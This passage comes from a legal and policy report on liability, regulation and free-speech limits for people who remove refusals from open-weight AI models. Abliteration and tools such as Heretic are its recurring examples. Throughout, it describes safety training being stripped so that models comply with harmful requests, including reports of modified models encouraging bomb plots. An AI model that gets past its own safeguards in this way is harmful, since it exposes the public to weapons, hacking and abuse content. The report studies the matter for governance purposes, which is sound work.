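Kajunju's argument has some common-sense force, but it is difficult to use against anyone charged as an accomplice, because the Supreme Court found in *Taamneh* and *Smith & Wesson* that knowing a kind of harm tends to happen is not enough.

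Josh Hawley, the Missouri Republican who chaired the hearing, wants Congress to make companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). On 1 October he and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, and Graham (2026) reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* that they had introduced it.

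The bill would amend the CFAA, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026). An agent's operator would face criminal and civil liability if they knew the agent would recklessly cause hacking damage. A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack, and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. Murphy said executives could go to prison.

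The developer's offence would be a big change, because "should have known" is a negligence standard. A prosecutor could win a conviction without proving that anyone at the company intended a crime, or even knew that the agent could commit one.

The senators had companies such as OpenAI in mind, but the bill's wording could also cover people who modify a model. Someone who takes an agent that can hack and strips out its refusals has removed a safeguard on purpose. If "developer" includes people who modify someone else's model, that person would be easier to convict than the company that built it. If it does not, the modifier might be liable only as an operator, and someone who publishes an agent without running it is not operating it. The bill deals only with hacking, so it would not help with bomb instructions or abuse images.

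Original developers of open-weight models would face greater legal risk. They know that people remove refusals, so a prosecutor could argue that refusals alone are not a reasonable safeguard for a model that can break into computers. This argument is similar to Ruth's negligence claim against Meta, but a criminal conviction could lead to prison.

The bill faces opposition from Hawley's own party. Most Republicans at the hearing stayed close to President Trump's position that new rules could make the country lose its lead over China. Ohm, who favours holding AI companies responsible, put more emphasis on civil law. He told the senators that state courts and the Federal Trade Commission could already act, and he urged Congress to make developers strictly liable so that nobody's state of mind would have to be proved.

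## AI-specific regulation and proposed laws

AI-specific statutes mostly regulate companies that train very large models. They identify these companies by computing power, revenue or both, and someone can remove a model's refusals with very little of either. Most people who modify models therefore fall outside these laws, even when the modified model is more dangerous than the original. Several recent proposals would hold the original developer responsible for what other people do with its weights, and a few would impose duties on the people who modify them.

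### When a modifier becomes a provider in the EU

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places its duties for general-purpose models, such as Llama or Qwen, on the "provider", meaning whoever develops a model and puts it on the EU market under their own name, whether or not they charge for it. Someone who changes an existing model can become a provider too, although the Act's preamble limits their duties to the change they made. The Act does not specify how big a change must be to make someone a provider.

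Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, which do not bind courts, someone who modifies a model becomes a provider if the modification takes more than one third of the computing power used to train the original model. The Commission calls this an indicative criterion and acknowledges that few modifications currently meet it.

Refusal removal is nowhere near the line. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations for each of the model's parameters (its weights) and each token of training text, a token being a word or part of one. For a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text, roughly the figures for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the total is

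6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ operations

and one third of that is 2.4 × 10²³. Suppose that a modifier spends an hour on one graphics card, which performs 10¹⁴ operations a second:

3,600 × 10¹⁴ = 3.6 × 10¹⁷ operations

This is roughly 700,000 times less than the threshold, which the card would have to run for about 76 years to reach. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate how much computing went into training the original model, the guidelines set a fixed threshold instead, which for most models is one third of 10²³ operations. The same card would still need more than ten years to reach that. Abliteration may not count towards the total, since it edits the weights directly and involves little or no training.

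Even a modifier who counted as a provider under the EU AI Act would have few duties that concern refusals. The provider of an ordinary general-purpose model has to keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, but none of these duties requires the model to refuse anything. The Act also waives the first two for many models with free and open-source licences.

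The EU AI Act requires providers to assess and reduce serious dangers only for models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Llama 3.3, which the Financial Times stripped of its refusals, took about 6 × 10²⁴ operations to train by a rule-of-thumb estimate, so it falls below that threshold.

The original developer of a model above the EU AI Act's systemic-risk threshold has to consider that others may remove its refusals. The EU's code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the Act, calls for safeguards that can withstand adversarial pressure, such as fine-tuning attacks, and that take account of how the developer releases the model. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025, but it still has to meet the Act's requirements for any such model it offers in the EU.

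A company can also become a provider without doing any training. Under the guidelines, if a developer has clearly excluded the EU from its release, whoever builds the model into a system and puts that system on the EU market counts as the model's provider. Meta's use policy for Llama 4 withholds the licence from people and companies based in the EU, though it lets them use other companies' products that contain the model. It is debatable whether this partial exclusion is clear enough. If it is, a business that sold a Llama 4 service to customers in the EU would have a provider's duties whether or not it had removed the model's refusals.

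### A test based on risk

Removing safety training takes an hour and can turn a model that usually refuses harmful requests into one that usually complies, so computing power is a poor measure of the change. Hacker and Holweg propose a test that combines a compute threshold with "consequence scanning", a structured review of a change's possible consequences, intended or not. The aim is to determine whether the change introduces a new risk or amplifies an existing one.

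They also recommend failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering method that ranks possible failures by severity, likely frequency and ease of detection. Refusal removal would score badly on detection in particular, because a downloaded model runs where neither its developer nor a regulator can see it.

The hybrid test would cover refusal removal only if a rise in risk were enough by itself. If a modification also had to use a lot of computing, the test would not cover abliteration, and neither does the one-third rule. Hacker and Holweg's scale of customisation shows how hard it is to judge a change by its extent. The scale runs from writing prompts, through fine-tuning, to distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a large one. Abliteration does not appear on it and would be hard to place, because a technically modest edit can undo most of a model's safety training.

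Hacker and Holweg would also align the AI Act with the new product liability directive, so that anyone who becomes a new provider under the Act also becomes a new manufacturer under the directive. Currently, a company that removes the refusals from Llama and sells the result may be a manufacturer under the directive, because it has increased the risk, but not the model's provider under the AI Act, because it used too little computing power.

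They also suggest a database of general-purpose models and modifications. Companies might well register, but someone who modifies models under a pseudonym on Hugging Face has little reason to.

### European rules on systems

The AI Act has separate rules for AI systems, which are models together with whatever makes them usable, such as a chat window. Anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties under Article 25, however little computing they used. High-risk purposes include screening job applicants and assessing people's credit.

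Removing refusals doesn't give a chatbot a high-risk purpose. A firm that sold an uncensored model to employers for sorting job applications would come under Article 25 because of that use, and the same would be true if the firm sold a model that still refused harmful requests. Amendments in 2026 also postponed the main high-risk duties until December 2027.

The same package added a ban that matters more to some modifiers, on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Under the deal EU negotiators reached in May 2026, the ban covers systems meant to make such material and systems that a company puts on the market without reasonable measures to prevent it.

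The second part doesn't depend on what the supplier intended, unlike the British offence of making or adapting a tool for abuse images. A company that removed the filter from an image generator and offered it to Europeans could hardly argue that it had taken reasonable measures. But a bare file of weights may not count as a "system", and the Act covers only supply in the course of a commercial activity, which excludes many hobbyists. The ban also doesn't cover a text model that explains how to make a weapon.

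### What the American states require

Congress has not passed a general statute on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. Three states have frontier AI laws, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A safety framework is a document explaining how a developer assesses and manages catastrophic risks.

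| Law | Whom it covers | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for those with over $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers, with the same revenue threshold | Publish a safety framework, and report incidents within 72 hours |
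| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |

The graphics card in the EU example would need about 280 million hours to perform 10²⁶ operations. California counts later fine-tuning towards the total, so a company can't stay under the threshold by splitting up its training. This rule doesn't make someone who modifies a downloaded model a frontier developer, because the computing that went into the original model doesn't count towards that person's total.

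SB 53 could still bring refusal removal to a regulator's attention indirectly. Its definition of a critical safety incident includes unauthorised modification of a frontier model's weights that results in death or injury. If someone removed the refusals from a large enough open-weight model in breach of its licence, and a person was hurt as a result, the developer might have to report it. The same edit to a model under Apache 2.0 would be authorised, so the developer with the more permissive licence would have less to report, unless the harm was catastrophic. A court or regulator might avoid that odd result by deciding that the definition covers only tampering with the developer's own copy.

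Texas's Responsible AI Governance Act, in force since January 2026, regulates by intent and has no compute threshold, so it covers hobbyists as well as large companies. It forbids developing or deploying a system that intentionally aims to encourage self-harm, violence or crime. It also bans developing or distributing a system with the sole intent of producing child abuse images, and intentionally developing or distributing one that holds sexual conversations in text while imitating a child. This last rule covers text models, which most laws on sexual material leave out. A person who removes all of a model's refusals can usually say that they had another purpose. That would normally defeat a claim about abuse images, but it is a weaker defense under the rule on conversations, which does not require a sole intent.

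### The rule on derivatives in SB 1047

In 2024, California nearly enacted a much stricter law, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047). According to a later California State Assembly analysis, the bill would have required developers of the largest models to write safety protocols before training, build in a way to shut the model down, and put reasonable safeguards in place.

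The final version of the bill extended the developer's duty of care to "covered model derivatives", which included copies that other people had modified. The original developer remained responsible for a fine-tuned copy until somebody spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning it and used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations. The copy then became a new model, and whoever had fine-tuned it became its developer. A hobbyist's abliterated copy would have fallen below the threshold for a new model by a factor of about 80 million, so the original developer would have remained responsible for it.

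SB 1047 would have required the original developer to take reasonable care, before releasing a model, that other people's small modifications did not make it capable of mass harm. This was nearly the reverse of the EU's approach, since the Commission's guidelines say that a small modification usually creates no new provider and no new duties.

Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, objected that developers cannot predict every use of their models and that the shutdown rule would deter them from releasing weights. The legislature responded to the second objection by limiting the rule to copies under the developer's control. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller ones might be just as dangerous. Even so, SB 53, which Newsom signed a year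 later, applies to models above a similar size. SB 53 contains no general duty to prevent harm from derivatives.

### Making the releasing developer pay

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published a model bill for state legislatures that goes further than SB 1047. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, would declare the development and release of frontier models an abnormally dangerous activity, a category that courts have traditionally used for activities such as blasting with explosives. The developer would be liable for catastrophic harm without any proof of carelessness or a defect.

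The bill defines catastrophic harm as at least 100 deaths, serious injury or illness to at least 500 people, major disruption of critical infrastructure, or more than $1 billion in property damage. A developer counts as a frontier developer if it has carried out a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations and has a model capable of causing catastrophic harm. A large company could be liable for a fairly small model, because the size of the particular model does not matter.

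Under the bill, the developer of an open-weight model would be liable for any reasonably foreseeable catastrophe that the model, or any model derived from it, causes within five years. The foreseeability requirement would protect developers very little, because Google has already called abliteration a known challenge for all open models. The five-year limit may not protect them much either, because another clause makes developers liable for "all" catastrophic harm from their frontier models with no such limit, and the bill has no rule for which clause prevails.

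Almost everyone except frontier developers would be exempt under the Act, so a modifier could be liable under it only if they were also a frontier developer. The exemptions expressly include hosts, companies that provide access to a model, end users, and suppliers of software libraries and other tools. The last of these exemptions would probably apply to Heretic. The exemptions do not affect other law, so a victim could still sue a modifier for negligence. The Act would also cancel any contract term that makes someone else cover a frontier developer's losses under it, so Meta could not use the indemnity in the Llama licence to pass such a claim on to a modifier.

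The practical argument for this arrangement is that a hobbyist cannot compensate hundreds of victims, whereas Meta or Google could, and that only the original developer can decide against releasing the weights. The drawback is that the developer pays all damages under the Act, even though it added the refusals and someone else deliberately removed them.

It would also stretch the traditional rule on dangerous activities. Under the Restatement, people are liable for such activities even when a third person's innocent, negligent or reckless conduct contributes to the harm. The Restatement does not mention deliberate conduct, but most catastrophes involving a modified model would begin with a deliberate act.

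If a state adopted the bill, developers might respond by making refusals harder to remove, but it would be easier to stop publishing their most capable weights. The bill would change nothing for ordinary crimes. Ruth, the passer-by injured by a home-made bomb, could not use it because her injuries fall far short of a catastrophe.

Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, a federal proposal, also focuses on developers. It would make it easier for third parties to sue them, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026).

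### Federal bills and the moment of release

Several frontier AI bills are before Congress. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare the three they consider most serious: the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

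The power to block an open-weight model is useful mainly before its release. The SAFE AI Act would give the government "targeted emergency authority to stop dangerous models", in the words of one sponsor quoted in the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). An emergency order could make a company shut down a closed model within hours. If the company had published the weights, the order might end official downloads, but it would not affect copies already on people's computers.

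The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December 2026, would require a licence before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone used them, even within the company. For open-weight models, the value of either scheme would depend on whether evaluators tested a model with its refusals removed. If they tested only the version the developer planned to publish, a dangerous model could pass because it refused their questions, and a modifier could remove those refusals the same day it was released.

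Hashim and colleagues rate the SAFE AI Act as the strongest of the three but object that most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. The Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This provision fits cases where an AI agent breaks into a company's network without being instructed to, but it fits poorly when a modified model does what a criminal asks.

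The July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) deals with weights more directly. It counts releasing a model's weights as a "substantial modification", a change in how the developer deploys the model that calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. It also defines deployment to include making a model available for others to modify. Under these definitions, a developer that assessed its model honestly would have to consider what happens once somebody removes the refusals.

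The duties apply to large developers, which the July bill defines by computing power, spending and revenue. To qualify, a company must have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. Its safety framework must explain how it protects its "nonpublic" weights from unauthorised changes, so the requirement does not cover models that anyone can download.

The bill defines a critical safety incident more broadly than California does, because an unauthorised modification of the weights counts even if nobody is hurt. Read literally, the definition would make every abliterated copy of a sufficiently large Llama model an incident, which Congress is very unlikely to intend. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Hashim and colleagues call the new version the least prescriptive of the three, with no binding federal safety standards.

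The AI Kill Switch Act would conflict more sharply with open release. Developers of the most powerful systems would have to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). No developer can do that to a copy on somebody else's computer, so a duty covering every copy would amount to a ban on releasing such models openly. If the duty covered only the copies a developer controls, as in SB 1047, it would not affect people who modify the models.

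The most open dispute about these proposals has been over whether to override state AI laws. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from which the FRONTIER Act developed, would for three years override state laws that specifically regulate AI model development, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) calls the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but says this clause makes it harmful on balance. Senate negotiators were also considering a bill that would override state AI laws and require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The three bills that Hashim and colleagues compare leave stronger state laws in place.

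Such a clause could create a gap in the regulation of modified models. The Great American AI Act would have the government write guidelines on "model tampering", but a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan describes those guidelines as voluntary. If a state passed a binding rule on removing a model's refusals, a modifier could argue that the rule regulated model development and that federal law therefore displaced it, even though federal law put no duty on the modifier.

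### Treating the modifier as a developer

A simpler approach would be to change who counts as a developer. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, has written a draft statute under which anyone who fine-tunes a model, or otherwise substantially modifies its weights, is the developer of the resulting version. The definition sets no minimum amount of computing. Its wording leaves room to include abliteration, which edits weights without necessarily training them. A modifier could still dispute whether the edit was substantial, but a legislature could settle this by defining "substantial" in terms of the effect on the model's behaviour.

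A second model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), on product liability, is narrower. It defines a "distributor" as someone who makes a frontier model, or a derivative of one, available in the course of business, and lists "fine-tuning for resale" as an example. This definition would cover a business that sold modified models, but probably not a hobbyist who gave one away.

Both definitions have a practical weakness. The duties that suit a large laboratory, such as publishing a safety framework or paying for an audit, make little sense for a student with one graphics card. If a statute imposed them on every modifier, most people who adapt models for harmless reasons would break it, but an exemption for small operators would cover most of the people who remove refusals. A legislature that wanted to regulate refusal removal could avoid this problem by defining that conduct in the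 statute.

### Laws against removing a safeguard

Chinese rules already protect a different safeguard, the labels that identify AI-generated content. Since September 2025, they have forbidden anyone to maliciously delete or alter these labels, or to supply tools or services for doing so. The rules do not depend on computing power or revenue, so they apply to individuals and toolmakers as well as companies.

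California regulates through the licence instead. Its AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, requires large providers of image, video and audio generators to embed hidden disclosures in their output. A provider that licenses its system must require the licensee by contract to keep the disclosure feature working. If the provider learns that a licensee has disabled the feature, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must then stop using the system. State and local government lawyers can sue to enforce this.

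A similar law on refusals would require Meta to act when someone removes a model's safety measures. Meta already forbids this but can choose not to enforce the ban. A statute could set a deadline for terminating the licence and let public officials pursue the modifier, even if Meta had no interest in doing so or would struggle to prove a loss. It would also stop developers from releasing the models it covered under Apache 2.0 or MIT, which contain no such ban.

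The scheme would still have the main weakness of licences, since a person who downloads a copy from a stranger may never have agreed to one. California has tried to address this by regulating the sites that host models. A 2025 amendment bars sites that offer model weights or source code for download from knowingly making available a generator that lacks the required disclosures. The rule is due to start in January 2027 and will apply to sites such as Hugging Face whether or not the uploader ever had a licence.

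Extending that rule to refusals would be harder. A host can check whether an image generator adds a hidden mark, but refusals vary from one prompt to the next, and even unmodified models comply with some harmful requests. A legislature would have to decide which requests a model must refuse and how often, which would come close to dictating what a model may say.

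## Free-speech limits on banning modified models and removal tools

A US law against refusal removal would probably face a challenge under the First Amendment, which bars the government from "abridging the freedom of speech". The Amendment limits only the government, so Meta can forbid refusal removal in its licence, and Hugging Face can delete a modified model, without raising a constitutional question. A state that banned the model, or a regulator that ordered it offline, might have to defend that decision in court. A judge would ask whether publishing the model or the removal software counts as speech and, if so, how good a reason the government needs to restrict it.

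### How strong the government's reasons must be

| Level of review | When courts use it | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| Rational basis | The law does not restrict speech | A reasonable link to a legitimate aim |
| Intermediate scrutiny | The law has another target but burdens speech along the way | An important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, and a burden not substantially greater than necessary |
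| Strict scrutiny | The law applies because of what the speech says | A compelling interest, and a law narrowly tailored to it |

The level of scrutiny often decides the case. Laws rarely survive strict scrutiny, according to an explainer in the legal publication Lawfare, but intermediate scrutiny is easier to pass. In *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), for example, the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a man who had burned his draft card to protest against the Vietnam War, because the government needed the cards to run the draft and that need was unrelated to the opinion he was expressing.

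### The cases on computer code

Code is hard to classify because it can explain an idea to a programmer and also make a machine do something. Three appeals courts faced this problem around 2000.

In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a mathematician wanted to post the source code of his encryption program, but export rules required him to get a licence first. Source code is the version of a program that people write and read. The Ninth Circuit ruled for him because cryptographers use source code to exchange ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. It gave no opinion on object code, the version that a computer runs. The court later withdrew its ruling so that it could rehear the case, and the government settled. *Bernstein* therefore has no legal force, though other courts still cite it (Rozenshtein, 2024, *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning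 Model Weights*).

*Junger v. Daley* (2000) concerned the same export rules. The Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code in general, because programmers use it to communicate. A court considers what the code does only later, when it weighs the government's reasons for regulating it. The Sixth Circuit chose intermediate scrutiny and sent the case back without deciding whether the rules were valid.

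*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) is the most useful of the three to a government that wants to ban removal tools. The defendant posted a program that decrypted DVDs, and the film studios sued under section 1201. The Second Circuit accepted that even object code can convey information to a programmer, but it upheld the order against him because the ban targeted the program's capacity to decrypt DVDs, which the court did not regard as speech. Like the DVD program, Heretic's code both describes a method and carries it out.

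A fourth appeals court has since taken a narrower view. New Jersey made it a crime to give unlicensed people computer files for 3D-printing guns, and a company that publishes such files sued. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, Krause (2026) wrote for the Third Circuit that the First Amendment does not cover code with no expressive purpose or use. Under this test, judges should consider the technical nature of the code, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, and what the code conveys, if anything. The company lost because its complaint did not explain its files well enough for the court to tell whether the First Amendment covered them.

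Defense Distributed's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), filed in August, asks the Supreme Court to resolve the conflict with *Junger*. Heretic's source code would almost certainly count as speech under *Junger*. In the Third Circuit, a toolmaker would have to show that programmers read the code to learn from it. That seems feasible for an open-source project that others study and adapt.

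### Whether weights are speech

Weights are harder to classify as speech than source code, because nobody writes them and nobody can read them. Rozenshtein argues that they mainly serve as instructions to a machine, so distributing them is generally not speech. He accepts that people can learn something from studying a model, but that is true of any object. He borrows a padlock example from the law professor Orin Kerr. Letting someone take a padlock apart may be the best way to explain it, but that doesn't make the padlock speech.

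Paradis (2024) takes the opposite view in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*. He describes a language model as a compilation of other people's speech, shaped by its developer's judgment about what to include. Courts protect that kind of judgment when newspaper editors exercise it. He also doubts that it matters whether people can read a model's weights, since a digital photograph is a string of unreadable numbers until software decodes it.

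The photograph example answers the point about readability well, but decoding a photograph returns the picture somebody took, whereas a model produces text that nobody composed. Paradis's argument is also weaker for modifiers than for Meta, because someone who abliterates a model has not selected any training data. A modifier could instead cite Barthold (2026), *AI + 1A*, which treats a company's design of its guardrails as an editorial choice. If that is right, removing refusals is presumably an editorial choice too.

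It is doubtful that model weights have a human author, which weakens copyright claims over them and also makes it harder to call them anyone's expression. If a developer suing a modifier for infringement persuaded a court that the weights do have a human author, it would strengthen the modifier's free-speech defence.

The modifier's best argument may rest on users' right to receive information, which the Supreme Court has repeatedly recognised. Barthold relies on this right because it does not depend on who or what produced the text. Even Rozenshtein accepts that a restriction on weights could violate users' rights if it kept them from using a model, just as a state cannot ban a video game merely because its object code is not speech. He adds that most people use models through a company's servers and do not need the weights, but this reply is weaker when the only versions without refusals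 must be downloaded. Salib, in a law review article, denies that a model's output is protected speech but would still give some protection to tools that help people speak or listen.

Courts have not settled whether the First Amendment protects chatbot output or model weights. In *Garcia*, the judge was "not prepared" to hold at an early stage that a chatbot's output is speech. Lyons (2026), in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, notes that the case's settlement left the question open. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, still calls the status of weights unclear. Rozenshtein has the stronger argument about the weights file itself, but a court could easily apply intermediate scrutiny for the sake of the people who use it.

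### Instructions that help someone commit a crime

The First Amendment protects much talk about crime. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader who spoke at a rally about taking revenge on the government. The Court held that a state can punish someone for advocating crime only if they intend to produce imminent lawless action and are likely to succeed. Someone who posts a modified model for strangers usually isn't advocating crime, and any crime committed with the model may be months away.

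Practical instructions get less protection. In *Rice v. Paladin* (1997), the relatives of three people murdered by a contract killer sued the publisher of *Hit Man*, a mail-order manual the killer had studied, for aiding the murders. The publisher conceded, for the purposes of its defence, that it had intended criminals to use the book and knew they would. The Fourth Circuit let the case go ahead, and the publisher later settled.

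The court indicated that the Constitution may require this sort of intent, and that foreseeing misuse would often not be enough. Otherwise a broadcaster could be liable when a viewer copied a crime from the news. Few modifiers would make the concession the publisher made, so a claimant would need evidence of intent, such as an advertisement aimed at fraudsters. Also, unlike the publisher of *Hit Man*, someone who uploads a model has not written any instructions, because the model generates them later at someone else's request.

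A company that runs the model is more directly involved in producing the instructions. In a suit over the Florida State University shooting, a victim's widow argues that OpenAI cannot use the First Amendment as a defense, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. Even Paradis, who wants strict scrutiny for laws aimed at models, thinks a state could ban AI systems from generating instructions for making illegal drugs or for murder-for-hire.

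### Three possible rules

**A ban on removing any refusal from any model** would be the hardest rule to defend. A refusal only withholds an answer, so the ban would depend on what the model might say, and a court would probably apply strict scrutiny if it thought speech was involved at all. The state would cite *Corley* to argue that it was regulating what a file does, but the ban could fail even under intermediate scrutiny, because it would cover a novelist or a safety researcher working alone at home.

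A ban on removing safety training would also give legal force to whatever a developer had chosen to block. Paradis describes how Chinese developers keep lists of sensitive keywords, including "Winnie the Pooh", a nickname used to mock Xi Jinping. An American who edited a Chinese model so that it would discuss Chinese politics would be committing a crime, and it is hard to see what harm the state could claim to prevent. The ban would be safe from a free-speech challenge only if the court decided that weights are purely functional and that users have no rights at stake.

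**A ban on distributing models tuned for a defined crime.** A state law against distributing a model that the distributor trained to write phishing pages and intended others to use for fraud would probably survive a free-speech challenge. Preventing fraud is a strong interest, the law does not cover general-purpose models, and the intent requirement follows *Rice*. Krause also observed that laws against distributing ransomware are not automatically unconstitutional.

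Minnesota has adopted such a rule without the intent requirement. Since August 2026, its law has prohibited website operators and software developers from letting users create realistic fake nudes of identifiable people. Kosseff (2026), in *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment*, describes it as a strict-liability law with fines of up to $500,000 each time a company allows someone to access, download or use a tool that makes such images. The reference to downloads suggests the law could cover an image generator with its filters removed.

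Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block Minnesota's law against "nudified" photos. A trial judge refused to suspend the law, mainly because xAI had waited too long and had not shown irreparable harm. In October an appeals court put the law on hold while the case continues, according to Reuters' *US appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). The Minnesota Attorney General's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) argues that any free-speech interest belongs to users, not the company that supplies the tool.

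The law's weak point may be that it does not require intent. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Supreme Court overturned a bookseller's conviction for stocking an obscene book because the ordinance did not require proof that he knew what was in it. A seller who was liable for every book on the shelves would stock only those he had read, and the public would have fewer to choose from. A host with millions of models could make the same argument.

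**A duty on commercial services to verify customers.** A state could require companies that sell access to models without refusals, such as Abliteration.ai, to check who their customers are. The rule would not ban any model or any answer. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires pornographic websites to check visitors' ages, applying intermediate scrutiny.

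The comparison is imperfect, because Texas was keeping children from material they have no right to see, while most of what an uncensored model writes is lawful for adults. A challenger would cite *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), which struck down a rule that made people return a card before the post office would deliver communist propaganda. Having to identify themselves can deter people from reading. The duty would be more likely to survive a challenge if it applied to specific dangerous abilities, such as breaking into networks, and let companies keep customers' names from the government unless it had a warrant.

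**Orders and licences.** Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which stop people from publishing until an official approves. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) think weights are probably not protected by the First Amendment, yet they classify restrictions on open release as a prior restraint. Although the status of weights is uncertain, Vagle would build First Amendment protections into any scheme for licensing them. In older film-censorship cases, the Supreme Court required a quick decision and prompt access to a judge, and it put the burden of proof on the censor.

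A government in a hurry may skip those steps. In June 2026, US officials used export-control law to force a frontier model off the market after it was in use. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* objected that the officials had no formal testing process and no agreed threshold for danger. A similar order against published weights would invite a free-speech challenge like Bernstein's.

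### Private censorship and harm to other people

Weidmann's argument for Heretic was about power as much as speech. He told NPR that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, this "will lock in power structures forever", according to WYSU. He had no constitutional claim against the companies he criticised, because the First Amendment does not bind them. In Barthold's view, it protects their choice of guardrails. Weidmann's argument is better suited to legislators. If a few companies decide what most chatbots will discuss, the freedom to alter a downloaded model is one of the few checks on them. Security testers and researchers also need models that do not refuse their requests.

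Weidmann's comparison with a search engine is also limited because a search engine does not encourage its user. Samuel Hunter of NCITE described abliterated models that respond to a bomb plot with bubbly enthusiasm, and he worries about the effect on someone who has no one else to talk to.

A user's freedom cannot be the only interest that counts, because the people who get hurt had no say. Three women told Minnesota legislators that a man they trusted had made fake sexual images of them and of dozens of others. One stopped going to work while six months pregnant, and another missed two months of work and went into debt. The man used image tools, so the women's testimony supports limits on those tools much more directly than limits on chat models. Foreseeable harm of this kind justifies rules on specialised tools and paid services, but it is a poor reason to punish someone who edits a chat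 model at home and hurts nobody.

### What a research exemption would need

Any broad ban would need an exemption for research, both to survive in court and to avoid stopping useful work. Meta's practice of considering requests case by case is a bad model for one, because it lets a company choose who may examine its product. The section 1201 rulemaking has a different flaw, since its exemptions do not protect toolmakers. A workable exemption would contain at least these terms:

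- It covers anyone who tests a model in good faith, including people with no university or employer behind them.
- The researcher does not need the developer's permission, and a licence cannot take the exemption away.
- It covers making and sharing the software that the research requires.
- The researcher keeps the modified model on machines they control and shares it only with people who have a research use for it.
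- They may publish their findings, but they warn the developer first and hold back details that would give real help with a serious attack.
- Other crimes remain crimes, such as generating images of child abuse or testing an attack on somebody else's network.
- Once a defendant produces evidence of genuine research, the prosecution has to disprove it.

The restriction on sharing is the term most open to dispute. Other scientists can check a result more easily if the model is public, and many modified models are no more dangerous than a library. But if the exemption covered public uploads, almost anyone who modified a model could claim it by writing "for research" on the download page. A legislature could allow public release of models that test below a set level of danger. A commercial service that sells to security testers could qualify for the exemption if it checked that its customers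 were testers.

### European proportionality review

European judges would spend less time on whether weights are speech. The European Convention on Human Rights protects the freedom to receive and impart information, and in *Autronic v. Switzerland* (1990) the European Court of Human Rights applied this to the means of transmission as well as the content. Judges apply much the same test to every restriction, without fixed levels of scrutiny. The law must be clear and pursue a legitimate aim, such as preventing crime, and the interference must be proportionate to that aim.

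European human rights law also gives more weight to the victim's rights. In *K.U. v. Finland* (2008), someone posted a sexual advertisement in the name of a 12-year-old boy, and Finnish law gave the police no way to make the internet provider identify the culprit. The European Court of Human Rights held that Finland had failed to protect the boy's private life. A European government could use that reasoning to defend requiring paid services to verify their customers, but it would still struggle to show that a ban on every private edit was proportionate.

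## Tamper-resistant models compared with legal deterrence

A government that cannot justify punishing every private edit might prefer developers to release models on which removing safety training achieves less. Researchers have tried two main approaches. One is to train a model so that its safeguards survive later retraining. The other is to leave dangerous knowledge out of the training data, so that removing the model's refusals exposes less. The second has worked better so far, but it protects against only some kinds of harm.

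### Training a safeguard to survive retraining

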